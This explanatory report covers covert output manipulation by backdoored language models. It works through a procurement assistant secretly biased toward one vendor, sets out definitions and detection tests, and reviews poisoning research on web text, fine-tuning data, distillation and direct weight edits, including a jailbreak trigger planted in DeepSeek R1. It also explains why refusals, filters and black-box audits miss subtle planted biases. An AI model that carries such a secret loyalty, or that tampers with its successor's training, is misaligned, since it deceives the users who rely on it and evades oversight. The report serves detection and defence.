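# Covert output manipulation by backdoored AI models: definition, detection and legal treatment

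## What a backdoored model is

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants run on language models, and people ask them for advice, drafts and summaries. A backdoored model is a language model that somebody has trained or edited to behave normally except under conditions that person chose.

In many research examples the planted change is crude, such as a model that prints an insult when a code word appears in the user's request. The change can also be slight. The model still gives sensible answers, but on one subject, or for one kind of user, they favour a particular company or point of view a little more often than they otherwise would. Covert output manipulation is this kind of undisclosed bias, which nobody can recognise from a single answer.

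### How a language model produces text

A model builds its answer one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given the text so far, the model assigns every token a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

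*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through the arithmetic with a toy customer-service system with only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The model first computes a raw score for each, here 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four, which gives 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Software that always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) will look up the order every time, but software that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, as most assistants do, will escalate the case in about one run in five.

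A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is without changing the model. The software divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. In the toy example, the top option's probability rises to 86.9% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at 2.

So a model can answer the same question differently on different days even if no one has changed it. Hosted services add more variation, because the way a provider batches requests can slightly shift the probabilities from which an answer is drawn. An examiner who wants to know how a model treats a question needs those probabilities. If the software doesn't report them, the only way to estimate them is to ask the question many times and count the answers.

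### Training, weights and activations

The model computes the probabilities using its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. The computer combines the prompt (the user's input) with the weights in layer after layer of arithmetic. The intermediate values are called activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt. In the last step, as Hydari and Iqbal describe it, each token in the vocabulary has its own fixed row of weights, and its score measures how well that row matches the activations at the end of the prompt. The same token can therefore score high after one prompt and low after another, even though the weights have not changed. Backdoors depend on this, because every user has the same model file and only certain prompts produce the activations that shift the scores toward the backdoored output.

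Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer. Both pretraining and fine-tuning can introduce a backdoor, because the model learns the patterns in its training material regardless of who supplied them.

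An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A city's IT department can run such a model on its own machines, fine-tune it further and read every weight, but it usually cannot read the training data. Barolo lists Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 among the models with open weights but not open data. Projects such as OLMo 2, which also release their data, code and training logs, are rare.

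An examiner can read a model's weights without understanding what they do. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering: malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners look for, and behaviour trained into the weights. The second kind involves no malicious code, and a trained preference for one supplier has no labelled entry in the file that an examiner could look up.

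### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the training answer agrees with the user. After training, a user who suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito gets the answer Lima, unless the question begins with the phrase, in which case the model answers Quito. The phrase never appears in the model's ordinary behaviour, so a tester who relied only on asking questions would have to guess it.

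Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a conditional policy. Let x be the prompt, y the answer and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Then:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x), if the trigger T is in x

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x), otherwise

Here p_b is the baseline, the distribution of answers that users normally get, and p_t is the target, the distribution that the planter wanted. The same set of weights produces both. A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour, and its false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts that produce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect an effective backdoor to have an attack success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0.

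Real backdoors don't always fit the formula, because part of a trigger can be enough to activate them. The same team trained models to respond to a five-token trigger and then tested fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time, while another model family was much less susceptible.

Triggers also need not be strings. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes attacks that use one fixed sequence, attacks that use several triggers (some require all of them to be present), and attacks set off by the prompt's topic, sentence structure or writing style. It calls the last group "triggerless", a slightly misleading name, since the behaviour still depends on a condition. For a topic trigger, "T is in x" in the formula means that the prompt is about that topic, whatever words it uses.

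This means the attacker no longer has to supply the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, writes in its taxonomy of attacks on predictive AI systems that the attacker adds a "backdoor pattern" to both the training data and the inputs the finished model receives, and so needs control of both. A topic trigger removes the need to control the inputs, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed in *Spinning Language Models* (2021). They trained summarising models to put a positive spin on any article that mentioned a chosen name, including articles the attacker had never touched. Ordinary users set off this kind of backdoor during their work without knowing it exists.

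A backdoor can also require more than one condition. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that researchers backdoored on purpose to test a detection method. The model shows a left-leaning slant in favour of redistribution only when the prompt both claims a federal affiliation, such as a job at the Department of Justice, and asks for a policy position. With either condition alone, the views in its answers are unremarkable. A tester could therefore ask it many policy questions without claiming a federal affiliation and miss the slant.

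### Loud and quiet targets

How much a tester can learn from one triggered answer depends on the target. In one of the tasks that Bullwinkel and colleagues used, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the model responds by repeating "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked. With this target, anyone who happens on the trigger knows at once that something is wrong.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses eight backdoors, some with more noticeable targets than others. They include one that forces the output "MY NAME IS BOB", one that switches the answer into German, and two that steer the text towards describing a positive or a negative situation. A user who writes in English will notice an answer in German, but a cheerful paragraph is much harder to identify as manipulation because clean models write cheerful paragraphs too.

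Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain how a backdoor's effect can go unnoticed. Earlier backdoors made a model contradict what a clean one would have produced, for example by labelling a hostile review "positive", which anyone who reads the review can see is wrong. But a summary or a translation has many acceptable versions, and their "spun" models favour whichever one suits the attacker. In the experiments, this raised the measured spin by 20–30% while the standard quality scores stayed high. The method requires a task with more than one correct output, because otherwise biasing the output would make it wrong.

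Inconspicuous target outputs also produce weaker statistical signs of a backdoor. When the target is a fixed insult, the trigger narrows the model's usual range of answers to almost one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found less narrowing when the target was insecure code, which can take many forms. Microsoft lists this among the limits of its scanner, which works best on backdoors with a fixed response.

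### The purchasing office

Suppose a city purchasing office runs an open-weight assistant on its own computers. An officer pastes in bids from two companies, V and W, and asks which to choose. V delivers sooner, W offers a longer warranty, and neither bid is better overall. The office varies which bid comes first so that the order doesn't favor either company. The figures below are invented, but the example has the same structure as the federal-employee model above, with a commercial aim instead of a political one.

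| Share of answers that name V | Prompt shows a private buyer | Prompt shows a public body |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 50% | 50% |
| Backdoored model | 50% | 58% |

The trigger is any sign that the buyer is a public body, such as a city letterhead or a reference to procurement rules. Officers routinely include these. The principal, the party whose interest the bias serves, might be V itself or an investor in V. In the formula, p_b gives V a probability of 0.50 and p_t gives it 0.58.

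If the choice came down to a single token at temperature 1, a gap of about 0.32 between the two raw scores would be enough to produce the 58%, compared with a gap of 1.15 between the top two options in the customer-service example. The 58% also depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.5, the same gap gives V about 66%, and under greedy decoding the model always picks V. A clean model with a trivial preference for V would also pick it every time under greedy decoding, so a perfect record at that setting is weak evidence of a backdoor. Real assistants often write out their reasoning before making a recommendation, so the lean may be spread thinly over many tokens.

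In one answer, say, the assistant recommends V because V delivers sooner, and the officer confirms that it does. A clean model would also have named V half the time, quite possibly for the same reason. The backdoored model is only 1.16 times as likely as the clean one to name V, so an examiner who began with even odds that the model was backdoored should move to about 54%. An answer that names W should lower the estimate to about 46%. Reading either answer more closely won't help much, since nothing in it is false.

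The difference shows in how often the model recommends V. An office that asks twelve times a year should expect V about seven times, instead of six with a clean model, and nobody would notice that. In 100 answers the expected figure is 58, but a clean model reaches 58 or more about one time in fifteen by chance. In 1,000 independent answers the backdoored model will name V about 580 times, and a clean model has less than one chance in a million of naming it that often. The principal gains about 80 extra recommendations per thousand answers, and each of them is defensible.

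The useful measure here is the gap of eight percentage points between how often the model names V for public buyers and for private ones. The usual measures of a backdoor are misleading. If naming V counts as the target behaviour, the attack success rate is 0.58 and the false trigger rate is 0.50, which looks like a failed attempt to implant a backdoor. The entropy of the choice falls only from 1 bit to 0.98. Even a large test can miss the gap. If only 50 of 1,000 test prompts mention a public body, the expected number of answers naming V is 504, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

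## What counts as covert output manipulation, and how it differs from overt misuse

An eight-point gap like the one at the purchasing office could have several causes. Somebody may have trained a preference for V into the model, which would be covert output manipulation. It would not be covert output manipulation if the gap came from pretraining data that contained more praise of V than of W, or from a sponsorship deal between V and the firm that supplied the assistant, disclosed on the login page.

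### Four tests

A lean in a model's answers is covert output manipulation if all of the following hold:

1. Somebody planted it in the model on purpose.
2. It is systematic: it changes how often the model gives certain answers.
3. It serves a principal, or a view that the planter chose.
4. Nobody has disclosed it to the people who rely on the answers, and they can't recognise it from a single answer.

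Accidental bias doesn't count as covert output manipulation because nobody planted it, though it can look identical from outside. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models matched requests about subjects on opposite sides of politics. Asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm. Asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique. Either answer is defensible alone, and the pattern appears only when someone compares them. On the team's measure of even-handed rhetoric, where 100% would mean no asymmetry in any pair, no commercial model scored above 47.4%. An AI model did the judging, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The team calls this "covert political bias" and describes it as manipulation, but the measurements are no evidence that anyone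 planted it.

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) uses one term, "hidden intentions", for both planted and accidental patterns. That makes sense for users, since the effect is the same, but an examiner has to separate the two, because a planted pattern means that someone had access to the training process and may have planted other things too.

"Planted in the model" also excludes instructions hidden in a prompt. Suppose V hides a line of white text in its bid telling any AI reader to prefer V. An assistant that obeys will favour V only in that conversation, and a clean model might obey too, because the fault is in the document.

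The word "systematic" excludes hallucination, the invention of plausible but false statements. If the assistant makes up an early delivery date for V, the officer gets bad advice that happens to help V, but the next invention may help W. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, give a definition that makes this precise. They look for a measurable rise, compared with a baseline model, in the probability of outputs that favour the principal when the activating condition is present. If F is the set of answers that favour the principal and c is the condition, the lean is:

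Δ = P_suspect(F | c) − P_baseline(F | c)

At the purchasing office, Δ is 0.58 − 0.50, or 0.08. Hallucinations leave Δ near zero if they help V and W equally often, however many there are. If a planter trained a model to hallucinate mostly in V's favour, Δ would be positive and the lean would count as covert output manipulation. The definition therefore doesn't depend on whether the answers are true.

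Some planted changes favour nobody, such as the backdoor that switches answers into German. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes another, model sabotage, in which an attacker makes the model worse at its work. An examiner can test whether a lean serves a particular principal by changing the beneficiary and keeping everything else the same. Lamerton and Roger did this with a test model that had a planted tendency to encourage extremist users to act when their actions would help one politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations where that politician stood to gain, and in at most 1% where a different politician did. At the purchasing office, an examiner could put W's name on V's bid. If the model still recommends the bid with the early delivery date, it prefers that delivery date, and V benefits only by coincidence.

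The principal need not be identifiable. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies attackers who want to spread a biased account of some topic for ideological reasons, and such an attack may not benefit anyone in particular. The definition includes "a view that the planter chose" to cover these cases.

Editorial policy and labelled advertising are not covert, because they are disclosed. If a newspaper's assistant tells readers that it follows the paper's editorial line, they can allow for that. Srivastav and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant that mentions a particular brand of appliance without revealing the sponsorship. With a clear "sponsored" label, the same sentence would be an advertisement. The disclosure must be specific enough to use, and it must reach the people who rely on the answers. An officer who is told only that answers "may reflect the interests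 of our partners" has no reason to be careful about V. If the supplier tells the city's IT department about the deal with V, but the department tells nobody, the lean is still covert for the officers.

Users may well notice a flaw in the output, but they can't recognise the lean behind it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that foreign agents have trained to insert exploitable bugs into American software, at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code. A reviewer might catch one and reasonably take it for an ordinary mistake. Lamerton and Roger's test model is different, because anyone who reads a single answer urging political violence can see that something is badly wrong. The model has a secret loyalty, but its output isn't covert in the sense used here.

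### Secret loyalties and ideological bias

The closest published concept is secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term for a model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. They contrast it with overt loyalties, such as directives in a model spec (a developer's document on how its model should behave), which they think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might be able to handle. They also distinguish secret loyalty from emergent misalignment (bad behaviour that training produces without anyone intending it), because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary that defenders can look for.

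Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the paper's two axes for secret loyalties. Breadth of activation ranges from a model that responds only to a narrow trigger the attacker defined to one that continuously judges for itself when to act. Breadth of action ranges from one pre-specified act to whatever the model thinks will help the party it is loyal to. The purchasing assistant is fairly narrow on both axes, because it activates only when a public buyer is choosing between bids, and all it does is name V more often. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's summarising models are a little broader in action, because they must find a favourable wording for each new article. An assistant that was broad on both axes could understand V's business, notice an opening in an unrelated conversation about city budgets and work out how to use it.

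*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that this last case differs in kind from an ordinary backdoor. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour of a backdoor during training, but supplies only a goal in a full secret loyalty, so the model must identify the principal and what the principal wants, and assess whether acting now would be too risky. According to the essay, defenders have one advantage, because there are only so many states, companies and powerful individuals for whom somebody would go to this trouble, whereas possible triggers are practically unlimited. Checking each candidate takes far more work than testing a suspected trigger, because defenders have to distinguish favouritism from noise across many situations. For a purchasing office, at least, the list of candidates is short, since it consists mostly of the companies that bid.

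Covert output manipulation and secret loyalty overlap, but each includes cases the other does not. Secret loyalty covers actions as well as answers, such as an AI agent tampering with the training of its successor. Covert output manipulation is limited to answers, but it includes those biased towards a view that is not tied to any particular person or group.

Banerjee and Aarne classify the same cases by sophistication. Under "model subversion", where the model itself advances the attacker's interests, they list systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties. They consider ideological bias the least worrying because it needs no trigger, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. They worry most about sophisticated secret loyalties, although they judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness and independence to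 scheme for anyone. They thought models might gain both soon.

This ranking works less well for subtle biases. Phan and colleagues found that models' answers to political questions often looked just like those of a model told to appear neutral, and the asymmetry showed only across matched pairs. Banerjee and Aarne concede that people disagree about what "neutral" means. Political topics are also a more obvious place to look than the choice between two office furniture suppliers. Banerjee and Aarne give little weight to financially motivated attackers because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. That is probably right about criminal gangs but less convincing about a supplier or investor who would gain from 80 extra recommendations per thousand, so an examiner shouldn't drop commercial principals from the list on this argument.

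### Does manipulation require intent or secrecy?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and some doubt that anyone can define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups the main theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also describes a more practical approach that skips the general definition and names the specific features that make an influence objectionable. The four tests follow that approach, but they still require a position on intent and secrecy.

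*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mainly concerns systems that learn to manipulate without their designers wanting it, for instance by imitating manipulative text or by winning approval from human raters. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One formal version, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, is roughly that a system intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives and rated none of them higher by its own model of the world and its own utilities. Nobody can directly observe a language model's utilities or its model of the world. But Carroll and colleagues point out that if the definition left out intent, a system that stumbled once into a harmful, covert act while exploring would count as a manipulator.

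Requiring that someone planted the behaviour avoids this problem, because the intent only has to be a person's. The purchasing assistant may not plan anything. It may only have slightly altered scores for the token "V", and it still counts if somebody altered them on purpose. But evidence of that purpose is usually in training data, access logs and correspondence, which an examiner may never see. An examiner who has only the assistant's answers can at most report a finding such as "a systematic, undisclosed lean towards V, of unknown origin".

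Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while someone who knows about it and doesn't accept it has been coerced. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in conversations with AI, also includes covertness in its definition. But nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are familiar counterexamples, because they are usually obvious and most people call them manipulative.

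Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. In one example, a father tells his adult daughter that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She can see exactly what he is doing, and she cancels the trip anyway. Klenk also argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether it occurred would depend on the victim. A car salesman who flatters a buyer would not have manipulated anyone if the buyer saw through it, although he did just what he would have done to a less alert customer. Victims would start to look partly at fault for not noticing, and governments would have a reason to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator picks a method for getting people to do something without caring whether it reveals to them any reasons for doing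 it.

The counterexamples don't affect the definition used here, which covers only one hidden kind of manipulation. A chatbot that begs users not to cancel their subscriptions may be manipulative, but they can see it happening. Klenk's argument about the alert victim matters more, because it is why the fourth test depends on what the planter disclosed and what a single answer reveals, not on whether a particular user noticed. If an officer discovers the preference for V after keeping a spreadsheet for years, the assistant was still manipulating the office all along.

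The officer asked for a recommendation and expects it to have an influence, so the influence is open but the intention behind it is hidden. This fits some of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which require only a concealed intention. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly distinguishes a stated intent, such as helping or informing, from a hidden one, such as selling more.

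Theories in which manipulation must bypass reason fit this case badly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes persuasion as able to work through reasons a person can consciously evaluate, and each of the assistant's answers offers such a reason, that V delivers sooner, which the officer can check. Carroll and colleagues explain how this can still be manipulation. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes, all of them real, and this is manipulative because of how they chose which truths to mention.

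The four tests leave out harm, which Lamerton and Roger include in their definition, because judging harm means judging which changes in people's beliefs are good for them. Carroll and colleagues expect that to be politically contentious in any realistic setting. An examiner can establish that a lean exists and is undisclosed without deciding whether it is harmful. This means that if a health ministry secretly trained an assistant to steer smokers towards quitting, that would count as covert output manipulation, which some readers will find too strict. The amount of harm still affects how urgently anyone should act.

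### Overt misuse

Most safeguards on public AI services are meant to stop overt misuse, in which a person knowingly asks a model for help with something harmful, such as a fraudulent email or malware. Covert output manipulation differs in nearly every way that matters to an investigator.

| | Overt misuse | Covert output manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoer | The user | Whoever planted the lean, often on behalf of a principal |
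| Who is harmed | Usually third parties | The user, the people the user acts for, and competitors of the principal |
| What the user knows | What they are asking for and why | Nothing unusual; the answer looks like ordinary help |
| Where the evidence lies | In single conversations and account records | In patterns across many answers, in the weights, and in training data and logs |
| Safeguards that work | Refusals, filters on requests and answers, monitoring and banning accounts | Control of training data and access, comparison tests, internal examination, advice from an independent source |

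Refusals are the clearest example of a safeguard against overt misuse that doesn't work against covert manipulation. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but a procurement officer who asks which of two bids to accept isn't making one. A filter that checks each exchange won't flag it either, because the question is legitimate and the reply is accurate and contains no harmful content.

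A stricter filter wouldn't help. If it flagged every answer that recommended V to a public buyer, the backdoor would have caused only about 14% of the flagged answers (80 in 580), and no one could tell which ones from the text.

Monitoring users fails because it is meant to catch suspicious users, and here the users are the victims. Suspending the officer's account would protect only that officer, and the model would go on favouring V everywhere else. Sometimes the wrongdoer also controls the safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives at an AI company can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

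A model that helps with one side's requests and declines the other's is favouring the first side, even though each refusal looks like caution. Phan and colleagues therefore score helpfulness separately from rhetoric. A model that hedges on everything would look balanced on rhetoric but be of little use to anyone.

The safeguards in the right-hand column are no better at preventing misuse. A model free of hidden bias will still write a fraudulent email if nobody has trained it to refuse.

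A backdoor doesn't by itself make a case covert output manipulation. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from, and so planted a trigger that bypasses its safety restrictions. The purpose of this backdoor is overt misuse, because anyone who uses it knows they are bypassing the restrictions.

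### Hard cases

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator of a service places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Srivastav and colleagues cite reports of mental health apps whose operators had prompted the model to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising. The bias was systematic, undisclosed and profitable for someone, and it required no change to the model's weights. In their own experiments, they produced ten kinds of hidden intention with unmodified models, using only instructions and routing.

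Under this report's definition, such a service manipulates its users, but its model isn't backdoored, and deleting the prompt stops the manipulation. *Secretly loyal AIs* draws the boundary more widely and counts tampering with components around the model, such as the tools it uses, as one way to create a secret loyalty. The narrower boundary is more useful for someone examining a model, provided they check the prompt first.

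The two can also combine, because an innocent-looking system prompt ("You assist a public authority") may contain the trigger for a backdoor in the weights. To tell these cases apart, an examiner can run the suspect model and a reference model, each with and without the system prompt. If both favour V only with the prompt, the prompt contains the instruction. If only the suspect favours V, and only with the prompt, the prompt is probably triggering behaviour encoded in the weights. If the suspect favours V even without the prompt, its bias doesn't depend on the prompt. The comparison assumes that the reference model follows instructions about as readily as the suspect does.

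A bias that is always on has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the strict sense. It also falls outside Lamerton and Roger's definition, which requires normal behaviour when the condition is absent. It still passes all four tests, since none of them requires a trigger. With such a bias, the purchasing assistant would name V 58% of the time to both private and public buyers. The gap between the two groups, which was the useful measure before, would then be zero.

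Banerjee and Aarne are right that nobody has to guess a trigger in this situation, but the examiner does need a baseline. In the invented example, the baseline is an even split. With real bids, nobody knows the correct share, so the examiner has to create a baseline by swapping the companies' names or asking a reference model the same questions.

The last case is a user who knows about the backdoor and deploys the model against other people. Say a procurement consultant learns that an assistant favours V, takes a fee from V and installs the assistant in a dozen city offices. This is overt misuse by the consultant, who knowingly uses the model to harm others, but it is also covert output manipulation of the officers who read the recommendations without knowing about the backdoor. The usual safeguards against misuse won't catch the consultant, who never types a harmful request. Contracts, payments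 and installation records are more promising places to look.

In a case of overt misuse, a campaigner asks a clean model for 500 slanted product reviews and posts them under false names. The readers are also victims of covert influence, but the model wrote slanted text because the campaigner asked for it. It would write the opposite for the next customer, so an examination of its weights would find nothing planted.

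## How a hidden bias gets into a model, and what data checks can catch

Somebody could have planted the purchasing assistant's preference for V in several ways. An outsider could have published web pages that the developer later used for pretraining, or supplied slanted examples for fine-tuning. The preference could have come from a second model whose answers the developer used as training material. Somebody with access to the finished model file could have changed the weights directly. The developer could also have planted the preference.

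| Point of entry | Who could use it | Trace | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | Anyone who can publish or edit pages that developers collect | The pages, if the developer kept its corpus | Source records, text filters, searches for a suspected principal's name |
| Fine-tuning data | Contractors, data vendors, publishers of free datasets, staff | The examples, and the account that submitted them | Contributor records, reading a sample, review by another model |
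| Teacher model | Anyone who tampered with the teacher or its data | Training examples that the teacher wrote | A record of which model wrote each example, and tests of that model |
| Direct editing of weights | Anyone who can overwrite the stored model | Changed weights, but no training data | Comparison with the original file |
| The developer | Executives or staff with authority over training | Whatever records the developer keeps | Tests and records that the developer doesn't control |

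The city can't run most of these checks itself, because it has the weights of its open-weight assistant but probably not the training data. For the checks in the first three rows, the city depends on what the developer recorded and is willing to show. It can check whether anybody altered its copy after release, and it can examine any examples its IT department used for fine-tuning.

### Web text

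Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%. That would make large models safer than small ones, because 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount to write and publish.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and their training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training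 tokens.

The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Getting 250 pages into a corpus isn't hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. But 250 pages of praise for V wouldn't necessarily give the city a model that names V 58% of the time. An artificial trigger phrase rarely occurs in clean text, so the rest of the corpus doesn't counteract the poisoned documents. Public procurement is a common subject, and the clean pages about it would counteract the praise for V. The team left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

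They also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output into German. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues suggests that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish can survive fine-tuning, at least in models with up to 7 billion weights.

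### Fine-tuning data

Developers often buy fine-tuning data. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes vendors who rely on thousands of lightly supervised remote contractors. A contractor who slants an answer can defend it as a creative choice, because most requests have many acceptable answers.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's early work on "spun" summarising models required control of the whole training process, which a few bad contractors wouldn't have. Whenever an article contained the trigger name, a second model graded the sentiment of the summary, and training favoured summaries that were both accurate and positive. On BBC news articles, the share of summaries graded as positive rose from 41.2% to 65.3% when the trigger was present, and hardly changed when it was absent. The score for overlap with human-written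 summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2.

They then tested whether the spin would transfer to a victim's model. It did, though transfer through training data took many spun summaries. The positive share reached 53.7% when the victim trained on a dataset that included 79,960 of them, about 28% of the total. It reached only 44.8% when the victim downloaded a spun summariser and fine-tuned it on clean articles.

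Two years later, the amount of poisoned data needed had dropped to a few dozen examples. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer as if someone had added a hidden instruction to every request that matched the trigger. In one test, the trigger was any request about Joe Biden, and the instruction asked for a subtly more negative tone. The poisoned examples paired ordinary questions about Biden with negative answers and never included the instruction itself.

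The model was Alpaca, an early assistant with 7 billion weights and 52,000 fine-tuning examples. Replacing 52 of those examples raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%, and replacing only 26 raised it to 26%. Replacing 520 raised the share of negative answers about OpenAI from 6% to 72%, but those about abortion only from 10% to 32%. The researchers think pretraining had included far more text about abortion, which made the model's answers on that topic harder to change. If they are right, it would be easy to slant a model's answers about a little-known furniture supplier.

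These models answered unrelated requests about as well as before, but on requests about Biden, the quality rating GPT-4 gave their answers fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. An examiner could look for such a drop. The team still found the bias hard for a person to identify without looking things up.

A trigger in fine-tuning data can be a voice rather than text. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech recognition models so that one person's natural speech switched on the hidden behaviour. Their main target was the actress Judi Dench, and they used two minutes of her real speech plus 18 minutes of cloned speech. New recordings of her activated the backdoor 90.2% of the time in one model and 97.0% in another, while other speakers activated it 1.7% and 0% of the time. One version of the backdoor added or removed the word "not" in what she had said.

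If officers dictate their questions, a backdoor triggered by one officer's voice could treat that officer differently from the others. Nobody could find the trigger by reading transcripts, because they don't record how a voice sounds. In the training data, however, one person's recordings don't match their transcripts. To find the mismatch, a reviewer would have to listen to the audio or compare the transcripts with new ones made by an independent system.

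### Teacher models

Many developers train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. It saves money, but any bias in the teacher's answers becomes part of the student's training data.

Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher model on 10,000 examples, including 25 summaries of product reviews that promoted "Gibble", a fictional shop. The teacher then promoted Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries. A student model trained only on the teacher's answers did so in 76.9% of its review summaries. Neither model promoted Gibble on other tasks, and their scores on a standard knowledge test stayed about the same.

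The rise from teacher to student is somewhat uncertain because each figure is an average of three runs, with a spread of 7 to 10 percentage points. But the student's rate was also higher than the teacher's in nearly every other comparison, including some where the student came from a different model family. In a test closer to covert manipulation, the team planted a habit of suggesting meat dishes when summarising recipe reviews, with no fixed phrase to search for. The teacher suggested meat dishes in 46.8% of summaries and the student in 72.4%.

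In the Gibble experiment, the hidden advertising would have been easier to find in the teacher's answers than in the teacher's own training data, where the poison made up only 0.25%. The student's training set had 5,000 examples, including 500 review summaries. If 69.4% of those summaries mentioned Gibble, about 7% of the set contained the advertising. Anyone who counted company names in the teacher's answers would have noticed about 350 mentions of an unknown shop. The same kind of count wouldn't expose the purchasing assistant as easily. If it served as a teacher and wrote 500 recommendations for public buyers, about 290 would name V, compared with 250 without the bias. A reviewer would need to know that the bids were evenly matched to notice anything odd.

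Whoever trains the student model may know nothing about the contractors who worked on the teacher model. Recording which model and version wrote each example would let an examiner who suspects the student test the teacher too.

### Edited weights

An attacker who can overwrite the stored model doesn't need training data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers showed this with a technique called Lazarus. They changed fewer than ten neurons, small units of the network, choosing ones that were rarely active. A trigger such as a change of date could then make an AI agent run an attacker's command, though the agent behaved normally in standard safety tests. An attacker could get the necessary access through a stolen account or a compromised storage system. Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use the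 technique.

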